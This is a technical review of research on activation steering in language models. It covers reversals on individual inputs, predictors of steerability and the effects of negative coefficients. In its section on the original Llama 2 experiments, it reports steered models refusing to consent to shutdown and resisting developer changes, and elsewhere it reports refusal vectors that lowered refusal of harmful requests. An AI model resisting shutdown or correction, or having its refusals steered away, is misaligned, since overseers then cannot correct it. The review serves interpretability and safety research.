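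On Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025, ordinary CAA moved almost half of the multiple-choice inputs the wrong way or not at all, which is close to what random vectors would do. The average slope was still positive, at 0.229, but well below the 1.259 for Llama 2 and 1.493 for Qwen 1.5. Qwen3-32B is both newer and larger than the other two, and results from one model can't show whether age, size or something particular to its training is responsible. They are still a reason not to assume that the shares measured on older models apply to current ones.

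Choosing the layer separately for each input reduced the share of Qwen3-32B inputs with no positive slope to 21.8%, so much of the failure came from steering every input at the same layer. Tan and colleagues' check found the best layer for a dataset's average but not for each question. On the two older models, the best layer for an input was on average 3.8 and 6.5 layers away from the best layer for its dataset.

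Gadgil and colleagues also changed the prompts in the way Tan and colleagues had. With one layer per trait, 22–31% of multiple-choice inputs then lacked a positive slope for Qwen 1.5, compared with 17% under the original prompt. For Llama 2, the share was 25–30%, barely higher than under the original prompt. The average slope turned negative in a few cases, such as for narcissism in Qwen 1.5 when the system message encouraged the trait.

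Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and report that the CAA vector had the wrong sign in most layers on three of their four tasks. I am wary of comparing this with the other results, although it sounds worse.

They built each vector from only 20 pairs of examples, compared with Braun and colleagues' 250 questions, and did not subtract the model's unsteered preference from their score. Their often-quoted reversal rates of 53–100% come from applying one small component of the vector alone, with 1–5% of its squared length, rather than an ordinary CAA vector.

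Averages on models of this generation look much better. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied CAA to Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7–8 billion parameters, on seven behaviours and with both signs of the coefficient. Raj chose each coefficient to give the largest effect without lowering accuracy by more than 3 percentage points on any of three general benchmarks. Of the 55 settings with a non-zero coefficient, 48 shifted the average on new questions in the intended direction by a statistically reliable amount. Across all the settings tested, including those with other accuracy limits, the average shift was about 12 percentage points of probability. Random vectors of the same length had almost no average effect, so the learned directions clearly matter. But Raj doesn't report how many individual inputs moved the wrong way, and many could have done so even with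 a 12-point average gain.

### What is still unknown about free text

Tan and colleagues used multiple choice because free text is hard to score objectively. They relied on earlier findings that a model's multiple-choice answers generally correlate with what it writes. That correlation is between averages and does not hold for every trait.

Raj checked this with 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the replies from 0 to 4 without being told which came from a steered model. For sycophancy, the average rose from 2.29 without steering to 2.77 with a positive coefficient, as the multiple-choice results would suggest. For refusal, the positive coefficient moved the average in the wrong direction, from 2.62 to 2.51, though a change this small may be noise. For hallucination, the average rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with either a positive or a negative coefficient.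 Good results on a multiple-choice test therefore don't guarantee that steering will have the right effect on a model's writing, even on average.

Gadgil and colleagues' open-ended test is closer to free text than a choice between letters is, and its results show no sign that reversals are rarer without the letters. But the model only assigned probabilities to prewritten answers. A vector could make a safe answer more probable than an unsafe one, yet the model might produce something different from both when generating its own answer.

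*When is Your LLM Steerable?* covers many more written replies.

 

The 2026 paper steers three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts each. A judge labels each reply as understeered, successfully steered or oversteered. As the coefficient grows, the share of successes first rises and then falls. The useful range of coefficients differs considerably between concepts, prompts and methods, so the effect of steering varies between prompts in free text as well. But we can't calculate a rate of reversal from these labels, because they don't distinguish between replies that moved away from the concept and replies that steering left unchanged.

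Measuring that rate in free text would require several replies per prompt at each coefficient, because written replies and judges' ratings usually vary between runs. Even if a vector had no effect, about half of the prompts whose scores changed would seem to have moved the wrong way. Researchers would also need to compare two sets of unsteered replies to see how many apparent reversals arise by chance. The logits of two answer letters don't vary between runs of the same input, so a fall in propensity measured from them is a real effect of the vector.

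The gap is larger still for the most capable current models. Qwen3-32B is the largest model for which the studies above report the share of inputs pushed the wrong way, and outside researchers can't add vectors to models whose weights are private. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer. A test that measures two logits immediately after the question skips that reasoning, which might correct or amplify the vector's effect.

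## Why do some inputs move against the vector?

An input moves against a steering vector when the vector points away from the direction that would raise the trait score on that input. This direction, the gradient, differs between inputs because the layers after the steered one process each prompt differently. A fixed vector can therefore strengthen a trait on most prompts and weaken it on others. Changing the vector's sign swaps these two groups, so subtracting the vector to suppress the trait can strengthen it on some prompts.

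### One vector, many gradients

For a small coefficient, the change in propensity on input x is approximately

change = α × (v · g(x))

where g(x) is the input's gradient and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose v = (1, 0.2) and two inputs have the gradients below.

| Input | Gradient | Change at α = +1 | Change at α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | +2 | −2 |
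| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 | +0.3 |

Subtracting v repairs input 2 but reverses input 1. To first order, every input that resists +v moves towards the trait under −v.

A negative dot product can come from a poor choice of vector or from inputs whose gradients point in opposite directions. The table shows the first case, since the vector (1, 1) would raise the score on both inputs, by 2 and 0.5. But if the gradients were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any vector that raised the score on one input would lower it on the other, so no fixed vector could control the trait on both.

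The share of inputs that reverse depends on how large the average dot product is relative to the standard deviation. If the dot products in a dataset follow a bell curve and a third of them are negative, their average is less than half a standard deviation above zero. For only 3% to be negative, the average must be about 1.9 standard deviations above zero. A larger coefficient scales the average and the standard deviation equally, so to first order it makes the effects bigger without changing how many inputs reverse.

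If the later layers were linear, the gradient for a given pair of tokens would be the same on every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model of this kind. In their model, each unit of α adds a fixed amount M(z) to the logit of token z, whatever the context. The slope of that token's probability is

p(z) × [M(z) − the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities]

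The weighted average depends on the context. The same vector can therefore raise a token's probability after one prompt and lower it after another, where steering raises the logits of the likely competitors even more. But the difference between two tokens' logits changes by the same amount in every context.

Suppose a multiple-choice test is balanced, so that A stands for the trait in half of the questions and B in the other half. If the vector raised A relative to B by the same amount on every question, half of the inputs would move the wrong way and the average effect would be zero. CAA has a positive average effect on such tests, so the later layers must combine the vector with the question, raising A where A stands for the trait and B where B does. This dependence on the input makes steering work on these tests, but it also allows some inputs to move against the vector.

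*First-Order Steering* (2026) converts an adapter, a small trained addition to a model's weights, into a steering vector. A first-order expansion gives a different vector for each input. The method uses their average as the single fixed vector because it has the smallest average squared distance from them. This compromise works well if the input-specific vectors are similar and badly if they fall into separate groups.

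For corrigibility, *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses its own nonlinear steering method to compute a displacement at each of many points in activation space. It then compares the direction of each displacement with the overall mean difference. The cosine similarities have several peaks, and the displacements form clusters. Because the displacements depend on the paper's method, they are only indirect evidence about which displacements the model itself requires.

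Uneven effects can also be useful. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) steers a neural network for particle physics to try to change only one region of a mass spectrum. Its first-order formula implies that the vector should line up with the gradients of particle pairs whose masses fall in that region and be nearly perpendicular to the gradients of all other pairs.

### Do the training examples agree on a direction?

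In a thesis written in 2025 and released in February 2026, Braun looks for the cause of reversals in the examples used to build the vector. A CAA vector is the average of one activation difference per training question. If these differences point in similar directions, a single vector can represent them all. Braun measures this agreement as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector, using 250 questions per dataset.

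Across 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat, higher agreement went with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Both rank correlations were statistically significant.

The steering vector is the average of the differences between paired examples. When those differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which makes the vector shorter. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable, it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be about 0.5 (an angle of about 60°) in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 (more than 75°) in the least steerable. So even where steering works best, the individual differences point in quite different directions. In the six most steerable datasets,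 between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs still moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector.

For most datasets, a vector built from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one built from 500, so a lack of data doesn't explain the disagreement. More examples would give a more precise estimate of the same compromise.

Braun also measured how well the vector separates the two sets of activations. He projected each activation onto the line through the two averages and calculated the discriminability index

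d′ = (distance between the averages) / √(average of the two variances)

If the averages lie at +1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each set gives a d′ of 4 and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and a great deal of overlap. Datasets with a higher d′ also had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. This makes sense because CAA shifts activations along this line, and if the two sets overlap, the same position can correspond to the trait answer on one question and to the other answer on a different question.

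For a dataset that was hard to steer, Braun found that two standard classifiers could still separate the activations with little or no overlap. This is little evidence that the model represents the trait along one direction that CAA misses, because he tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations he had used to train them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels. Activations from new questions would be a better test.

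Braun concludes that steering is unreliable because the model doesn't represent some traits along a single direction. He also warns that his evidence is correlational and that a common cause might produce both the agreement among the differences and the successful steering. One of his comparisons gives this warning some support. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. With instructions and no filled-in answer letter, 10 pairs produced nearly the same vector as 500 for most datasets.

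This comparison is a rough experiment because it raises agreement while the trait and the model stay the same. Higher agreement did not make steering more reliable, probably because an instruction adds much the same text to every positive example, and therefore much the same component to every difference. That component makes the differences more alike whether or not the instruction affects how the model answers a new question. It seems that agreement is a useful warning sign when comparing traits under one prompt format, but that researchers can raise it without making steering more reliable.

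The same comparison shows that whether an input moves against the vector depends partly on which vector is used. Braun found that datasets that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others. Individual inputs were much less consistent, and their steerability with the vector built from worked examples had a negative rank correlation with their steerability with many of the other vectors. An input that moves against one sycophancy vector may therefore move with another. This follows from the first-order formula, in which the sign of the effect depends on both the vector and the gradient.

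### Separation in newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested similar predictors on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets cover personas, truthfulness and safety. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and the other half to measure steerability, and repeated this at different layers.

Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

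SNR = (length of v)² / (total variance of trait activations + total variance of other activations)

For example, a vector of length 3 and total variances of 20 and 25 give an SNR of 9/45 = 0.2. Across all models and datasets, the correlation between SNR and steerability was 0.76, so SNR accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82.

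They compared SNR with directional agreement and two measures of shape. Manifold capacity reflects how easily a flat boundary separates the two sets of activations after projection into fewer dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences effectively occupy. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability after removing differences between datasets or between layers, and includes a test on artificial data.

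| Measure | Steerability, datasets controlled | Steerability, layers controlled | Recovery of the true direction in artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Directional agreement | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.42 |

Even within a single dataset, SNR predicts which layers steer better, so the correlation between SNR and steering performance doesn't come only from some traits being easier to steer than others.

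However, the correlation is less informative about reversals than it looks. Bhattarai and Alhanai measure the slope of the average propensity, not the share of inputs that move the wrong way. The vector's length also affects both of the quantities being correlated. Doubling v without changing its direction doubles the slope to first order and quadruples the numerator of the SNR, so some correlation would appear even if every vector pointed in an equally good direction.

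They partly checked this on the persona datasets by correlating the ratio's numerator and denominator with steerability separately. The full ratio generally correlated more strongly than either part, except on Qwen 3 4B, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Giving every vector the same length before measuring the slope would be a cleaner test. The share of reversed inputs avoids the problem, because a vector's length doesn't affect the sign of a small effect. Braun's results are therefore more relevant to reversals, even though they come from one older model.

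Bhattarai and Alhanai used artificial data to investigate why SNR might predict steering. They generated activations by adding a known trait direction to between 20 and 120 distracting features. In each of 6,000 runs, they built a CAA vector from 400 pairs and measured its cosine similarity to the known direction. SNR correlated strongly with this similarity (0.91), more weakly with the number of active distractors (−0.33), and not with how much the features overlapped (−0.01).

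Part of this result follows from the design. The runs differ in how much more strongly the positive examples express the trait than the negative ones, and a larger gap raises both the signal-to-noise ratio and recovery of the true direction. The artificial activations are also not passed to a model, so nothing is steered. Most importantly, the setup assumes that one true direction exists, so it can show that noise hides this direction but not whether a real trait has several.

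*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*) found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. If the true correlation were 0.76, a result this low would be very unlikely with 50 behaviours, but the study used different measures of both separation and steering success.

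Its separation score is the raw difference between positive and negative examples, ignoring their spread, so it resembles the numerator of the SNR formula above without the denominator. The paper describes this difference once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, which leaves its meaning unclear. Bas and Novak used GPT-4.1's average trait rating of the steered replies. They did not measure the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour that the model already shows could score well even if steering did nothing. The two results don't contradict each other, but the evidence for separation as a predictor comes from answer logits and may not hold for free text.

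A more basic limitation is that separation describes only the activations, not what the later layers do with them. A vector could separate the training examples perfectly and still be perpendicular to every gradient, in which case adding it would have no first-order effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a measure closer to the gradient, called linear accessibility, which is high when a concept lines up with the model's output. Correlations between linear accessibility and the effect of steering range from 0.72 to 0.87. For some concepts that were present in the activations but not lined up with the output, steering worked only at late layers.

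A vector built for one trait can steer another trait more accurately than that trait's own vector. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* tried vectors from several datasets on each of seven targets and recorded how accurately they moved prompts in the intended direction. Only one target did best with its own vector. For one self-awareness dataset, the most accurate vector came from a corrigibility dataset and moved prompts in the intended direction with 72.6% accuracy, although the cosine similarity between the two datasets' vectors was −0.42. Picking the best of several vectors favours lucky results, so the exact ranking may not replicate. Still, a vector that points partly away from a trait's own vector can strengthen that trait on most prompts, so negative cosine similarity alone doesn't show that a vector will have the opposite effect.

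### Does a small part of the vector do the damage?

Azizi and colleagues attribute the problem to the vector rather than, as Braun does, to how the model represents some traits. They argue that a small part of each CAA vector lies along directions to which the model is extremely sensitive, and that removing this part makes steering more reliable.

Their analysis defines the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability of a chosen token that would begin the desired reply, such as the "I" of "I can't help with that". The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over prompts. It describes how fast the gradient changes as the vector changes. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction with its own curvature, λ. Moving a distance d along that direction adds ½λd² to the first-order change in the loss. Sharp directions have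 the largest curvatures in magnitude and flat directions the smallest.

Suppose a vector is (0.2, 1), with a curvature of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The second-order change is ½ × 100 × 0.04 = 2 along the first axis and ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 along the second. The first component makes up about 4% of the vector's squared length but causes 80% of the second-order change.

Azizi and colleagues estimated the Hessian from 12 prompts per task in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. They then subtracted the part of the CAA vector along the 15 directions of highest curvature. This removed 1–5% of the vector's squared length and left a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.974 to the original.

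The theory explains why a small component can have a large effect, but not why the effect should be harmful. The paper argues that the later layers amplify sharp directions in ways that vary erratically between inputs, but large curvature alone doesn't imply that they do. In a model with two possible tokens and linear later layers, the sharpest direction would be the gradient, which is the best direction to steer along. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the sharp component helps or harms.

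They find that CAA vectors often have the wrong sign. In each task, the vector is meant to produce the safer or more honest behaviour, such as correcting a user's misconception. They report the wrong sign in half of the 12 combinations of three models and four tasks: sycophancy in all three models, refusal in Qwen and Llama, and toxicity in Llama.

Some of this evidence is weak because the token-level score doesn't subtract the unsteered preference. For refusal in Qwen, the score was close to zero both with the CAA vector (−0.006) and with only its flat part (+0.013). For toxicity in Llama, the scores were −0.010 and +0.390. This large gap suggests that the flat part works much better than the whole vector, but not that the whole vector lowers the target's probability.

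The written replies are more convincing because they are compared with unsteered ones. At α = 5, vectors meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44% in Qwen and from 62% to 24–52% in Llama, depending on the layer. After sharp removal, the rates were 88–98% in Qwen and 74–76% in Llama.

Even so, it seems more likely that α = 5 is too strong than that the refusal vector has the wrong sign. In a separate check on harmless requests that sound harmful, Azizi and colleagues steered Qwen at layer 10, one of the layers where they call the vector inverted. An inverted vector should have made refusals rarer, but wrongful refusals rose from 4% without steering to 16% at α = 1, and the model fully refused 53% of these requests at α = 2. Their main test detects refusals mostly by keywords, so if α = 5 garbles the text, the test could count that as a failure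 to refuse.

### What happens when an inverted vector changes sign

Azizi and colleagues tested whether the wrong sign was the whole problem by subtracting the vector in the conditions they had identified as inverted. The table shows the refusal rates for the two conditions they report in detail. For Llama, the last column gives the range across layers.

| Condition | Unsteered | CAA vector added | CAA vector subtracted | Sharp part removed, then added |
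|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 10 | 78% | 44% | 68% | 98% |
| Llama, layer 14 | 62% | 24% | 38% | 74–76% |

Subtracting the vector produced more refusals than adding it, but fewer than not steering. With 50 replies per condition, the 10-point drop from the unsteered rate in Qwen could be chance, but the 24-point drop in Llama is less likely to be. Across all four inverted refusal conditions, the vector without its sharp part outperformed the subtracted vector by 23–38 percentage points.

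Splitting these results into odd and even parts shows why changing the sign was not enough. In Qwen, the odd part is (44 − 68)/2 = −12 points and the even part is (44 + 68)/2 − 78 = −22 points. In Llama, they are −7 and −31. Most of the harm is therefore the same at both signs. The second-order term is also the same at both signs, because ½λd² doesn't change when d becomes −d. But broken text at a high coefficient would produce the same pattern, so the split doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

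Adding and subtracting the vector worked about equally poorly on sycophancy. Subtracting it did worse than adding it in 6 of 10 conditions, and worse than sharp removal in 8 of 10. Sharp removal brought only modest gains. In a repeat of the test with 200 replies per condition, sharp removal improved on CAA in all ten conditions, but by no more than 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These experiments change only the vector and keep the model, prompts and coefficient the same, so any change in the replies must come from the vector. This makes them stronger causal evidence than the correlations with agreement or SNR. Sharp removal beat CAA in all 25 conditions tested with written replies. Removing the directions along which activations vary most in ordinary text slightly worsened the token-level score in the one setting reported, so removing just any prominent directions doesn't seem to help.

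The interventions don't establish why sharp removal works. Azizi and colleagues compared the original and cleaned vectors at the same coefficient, which was 3 or 5 in the main tests of written replies. On Llama, sharp removal cut the difference between the steered and unsteered predictions to between a quarter and a third of its size under CAA. The cleaned vector therefore has a much weaker effect, and the original vector might have worked just as well at a smaller coefficient. Comparing each vector at its own best coefficient would settle this.

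Their results for written replies are also averages, so we can't tell from them whether sharp removal reduces the share of individual inputs that move the wrong way. Gadgil and colleagues still have the most direct method for reducing that share. They more than halved it on Qwen3-32B by choosing the steered layer separately for each input.

Researchers could test the first-order explanation more directly by calculating v · g(x) for every test question and checking whether its sign predicts which inputs reverse. This takes one backward pass per question. If the prediction held at small coefficients but failed at the ones people use, curvature would be the main problem. If it held at both, the reversals would come from gradients that point in different directions across inputs, and changing the sign of the vector could only change which inputs reverse.

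## Does a negative coefficient produce the opposite trait?

A negative coefficient usually weakens the trait, but it produces a clear opposite less often. The clear cases come mainly from vectors built from examples of both extremes, such as extraverted and introverted replies. Subtracting that vector makes the model more introverted. When the negative examples are plain, honest replies, subtraction tends to produce replies like them. For a few behaviours, a negative coefficient has almost no effect or moves the score in the same direction as a positive one.

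### The original experiments on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested all seven of their behaviours at α = −1 and α = +1, with 50 questions for each. The table gives changes from the unsteered scores, calculated from their results. Multiple-choice changes are in percentage points of probability, and free-text changes are in points on GPT-4's rating scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the rating instructions.

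| Behaviour | 7B, multiple choice, −1 | 7B, multiple choice, +1 | 13B, multiple choice, −1 | 13B, multiple choice, +1 | 7B, free text, −1 | 7B, free text, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | −15 | +45 | −2 | +17 | +0.32 | +0.68 |
| Corrigibility | −44 | +27 | −12 | +26 | −0.52 | +1.88 |
| Hallucination | −42 | +9 | −12 | +24 | −0.68 | +0.56 |
| Preference for short-term reward | −35 | −2 | −5 | +17 | −1.45 | +2.73 |
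| Acceptance of shutdown | −7 | +28 | −7 | +28 | −0.47 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | −15 | −7 | −7 | −3 | −0.32 | +0.68 |
| Refusal | −32 | +15 | −22 | +8 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The paper calls the vector "Survival Instinct", but its positive direction corresponds to accepting shutdown. At α = +2, the model told its developers to feel free to unplug it, and at α = −2 it refused to consent.

On multiple-choice questions, negative coefficients were more reliable than positive ones. They lowered the average score for every behaviour in both models. Positive coefficients did not raise sycophancy in either model; it fell with both signs, but by different amounts. They also slightly lowered the preference for short-term reward in the smaller model.

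For corrigibility, hallucination and short-term reward, the negative sign had more effect in the smaller model and the positive sign had more effect in the larger one. Differences in the models' behavior before steering probably explain part of this. For example, the probability of the hallucinated answer was already 81% in the smaller model but only 54% in the larger one, so it had less room to rise in the smaller model.

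In the smaller model, the negative coefficient lowered four behaviours from well above 50% to below it, so the model favoured the other answer on average. These behaviours were corrigibility (64% to 20%), hallucination (81% to 39%), short-term reward (75% to 40%) and refusal (74% to 42%).

When a negative coefficient makes a model less likely to choose the answer that shows a behaviour, whether this counts as producing the opposite trait depends on the alternative answer. For corrigibility, the alternative to accepting a change from developers is resisting it, which is a trait in its own right, so the drop in probability counts as producing the opposite trait. For hallucination, the alternative is an accurate answer, which is just the absence of hallucination, so the same drop counts as suppression.

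The free-text results are weaker. The refusal score stayed at about 4.6 at all three coefficients, even though the multiple-choice probability of refusing had fallen by 32 points. The score for coordination with other AIs rose with both positive and negative coefficients, but it started so close to zero that the rise at −1 may be noise. Short-term reward is the clearest case of an opposite trait, because GPT-4's instructions define 0 as a clearly long-term perspective. That score fell from 1.65 to 0.20, but the unsteered model was already close to the long-term end.

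Panickssery and colleagues also give sample replies at α = ±2. With the corrigibility vector subtracted, the model refused to adopt a more formal tone, replying that it had to be "fun and engaging", which is a kind of resistance. With the vector for coordination with other AIs subtracted, it replied that it would report a security flaw to its developers, as an ordinary assistant would.

Subtracting the refusal vector had a less expected effect when the model was asked for its favourite planet. It called itself a space enthusiast and chose Earth. With the vector added, it first said it had no personal preferences. The vector therefore seems to affect how the model describes itself as well as whether it complies.

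The hallucination vector is further evidence that a negative coefficient may not produce the opposite trait. Subtracting it from the larger model lowered the average probability of the correct answer on a general-knowledge test from 0.63 to 0.57, whereas a general gain in accuracy should have raised scores. This may be because many of the accurate answers to the training questions reject a false premise, so the negative direction may represent rejection as much as accuracy.

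### High and low ends of the Big Five

Personality traits are a better test because both ends of the scale have names. Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and irritability). Low extraversion is introversion, and low agreeableness includes being competitive and sceptical of others.

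In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared three ways of steering these traits in small Llama models. Activation addition, which adds αv as in CAA, was the only one that reliably strengthened and weakened all five traits. Probe steering and directional ablation gave partial control at best.

Probe steering adds a direction taken from a trained classifier. The classifier can use any feature that helps separate the two sets of activations, including features that later layers don't use, so its direction may predict a trait well without affecting it.

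Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the trait direction:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

where u is the steering vector scaled to length 1. If the activation has a component of 3 along u, ablation reduces it to 0. If the component is −2, ablation raises it to 0. The operation has no sign to flip and always stops at zero, so it is better suited to suppressing a trait than to producing either extreme.

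Sheta highlights "behavioural asymmetry" in the subtitle but reports in the abstract that activation addition worked in both directions. Both can be true if the asymmetry is mainly between methods and between traits. The abstract's claim of reliable control over all five traits is harder to reconcile with its statement that neuroticism was difficult to steer in either direction. Neuroticism may have moved the intended way, but only slightly. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably.

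*The Steerable Self* has a nearly identical abstract and probably describes the same project, so it should not count as a separate confirmation. It reports that activation addition raised the judge's average score by about 25% at the best layer, but gives no matching figure for the low direction.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results for both directions in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. They built each vector from 5,000 replies high in a trait and 5,000 low in it, then steered five models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. GPT rated the models' answers to personality questions from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores averaged over the five models.

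| Trait | Steered low | Unsteered | Steered high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Extraversion | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Neuroticism | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Steering in the low direction reduced the score in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and trait. The exception was neuroticism in Ministral-8B, which already had the lowest possible score. The high direction also worked in 24 of 25, failing only for agreeableness in Qwen-14B.

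Steering had a larger average effect in the low direction for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. It lowered agreeableness by 2.3 points but raised it by only 0.4, so the negative side is not always weaker. However, some of the low-scoring text was less fluent.

Scores fell well below both the unsteered level and the middle of the scale for every trait, which is good evidence that a negative coefficient can push the model past neutral. This also fits how Bhandari and colleagues made the vectors. Their negative examples showed the opposite trait, so subtracting the vector moved the model towards similar replies.

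Steering in the high and low directions also produced different scores on questions about everyday social situations. In Llama-3-8B, the average gap was about 2.1 points, compared with 2.64 on the personality questions. In Ministral-8B, the gaps were about 2.7 to 3.2 points, compared with an average of 2.3 on the personality questions. These gaps are large, but each covers only one trait at a time, so they don't show that a model steered towards introversion behaves like a coherent introvert across many conversations.

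Neuroticism was much easier to raise here than in Sheta's study, going from 1.6 to 4.0 in Llama-3-8B. Similarly, Feng and colleagues raised their judge's score for nervousness from 13.0 without steering to 45.6 at α = +1 and 96.8 at α = +2. How hard it is to raise neuroticism therefore seems to depend on the model or method. Difficulty lowering it is less surprising, because an assistant that is already calm can't become much calmer.

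Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, also raised neuroticism in Gemma-2-2B, by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. They built their vectors from examples of high and low trait levels, which suited a test of both directions, but they steered only towards the high end. Their results therefore don't show whether subtracting the vectors would have lowered the traits.

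### When the score can't tell suppression from the contrary trait

Feng and colleagues used replies with the trait suppressed, not reversed, as their negative examples. Subtraction had quite different results depending on the trait.

| Vector | Score at α = −1 | Unsteered score |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 |
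| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Subtracting the compassion vector reduced compassion, but the model was still fairly compassionate, and the score gives no evidence that it became self-interested. Even with the self-interest vector added at α = +2, the self-interest score reached only 20.8. Subtracting the calm vector made the model much less calm, but a calmness score of 54.8 could come from a worried reply or just a lively one.

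Feng and colleagues come closer to testing the contrary trait, using a questionnaire on which each dimension has two ends. Adding the outgoing vector while subtracting the solitary one raised extraversion more than adding the outgoing vector alone. Subtracting "solitary" therefore seems to push towards sociability as well as away from solitude, although the two vectors point in strongly opposite directions, so combining them this way is largely equivalent to using a longer outgoing vector. A cleaner test would be to subtract "solitary" alone and rate the replies for outgoingness.

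A forced choice can make suppression of a trait look like the opposite trait. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They used linear regression to find directions in the model's activations that predicted the scores.

In a test of the extraversion vector, the model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As the steering coefficient α rose from −0.4 to 0.4, its choices shifted steadily from introverted statements, such as "I don't talk a lot", to extraverted ones, such as "I am the life of the party".

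The model always had to select five statements, so this apparent bidirectional control may reflect only a loss of extraversion. If steering lowered only the model's preference for extraverted statements, it would still have had to pick introverted ones to reach five. Letting the model select no statements, or having it rate each one separately, would distinguish introversion from a lack of extraversion.

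The other tests by Frising and Balcells give little evidence that steering can reliably make the model introverted. Steering had little visible effect on open-ended replies. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model kept choosing extraverted statements at every coefficient they tried. Their regression directions are a kind of probe, so these weak results agree with Sheta's finding that probe steering is less reliable than activation addition. The results may also be weak because personality is hard to see in answers to questions such as what the primary colours are.

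### Less sycophantic or more contrarian?

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) test sycophancy more directly in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on questions in which a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two positions, one of which matches the user's. They scored sycophancy as the model's propensity for the matching answer.

They compared a CAA sycophancy vector with vectors for six roles from Lu and colleagues' library. Three roles are critical (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three are conformist (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator). Each role vector is the model's average activation in that role minus its activation as the default assistant, scaled to length 1. None of the role vectors was made from sycophancy data.

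For each vector, the researchers chose a coefficient on one set of questions and tested it on another, with a small overlap between runs. They also report two more critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, which they left out of the main comparison. The table shows how much the sycophancy score changed from its unsteered average, which was 1.01 for Gemma and 3.00 for Qwen.

| Vector | Gemma | Qwen |
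|---|---|---|
| CAA sycophancy | −0.88 (subtracted) | −1.97 (subtracted) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 (added) | −1.82 (added) |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 (added) | −2.27 (added) |
| Judge | −0.56 (added) | −1.70 (added) |
| Peacekeeper | −0.05 (added) | −0.71 (subtracted) |
| Pacifist | +0.10 (added) | Output broke down |
| Collaborator | +0.05 (added) | −0.03 (subtracted) |
| Scientist | −0.51 (added) | −0.98 (subtracted) |
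| Contrarian | −0.29 (added) | −2.27 (subtracted) |

Subtracting the CAA vector made both models less sycophantic, but neither became contrarian on average, which would mean rejecting the user's position more often than not. After subtraction, the scores were about 0.13 for Gemma and 1.03 for Qwen, so Gemma still slightly favoured the answer that matched the user's opinion, and Qwen clearly did. The share of matching answers fell from about 60% to 51% in Gemma and from 84% to 63% in Qwen.

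Kelkar and colleagues also gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims to see whether it would start rejecting true ones. With the CAA vector subtracted, it gave the correct fact for all 16, as it did without steering and with either the Skeptic or the Judge vector. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it gave 13 correct answers, and the other three replies were too unclear to score.

This strongly supports calling the result suppression, though the test covered only 16 claims. A single AI reviewer graded the replies and knew which vector had produced each one. Most of the saved replies also stopped at 500 characters. Still, if subtracting the sycophancy vector had made the model contradict everything, it should have disagreed when the user said that 2 + 2 = 4.

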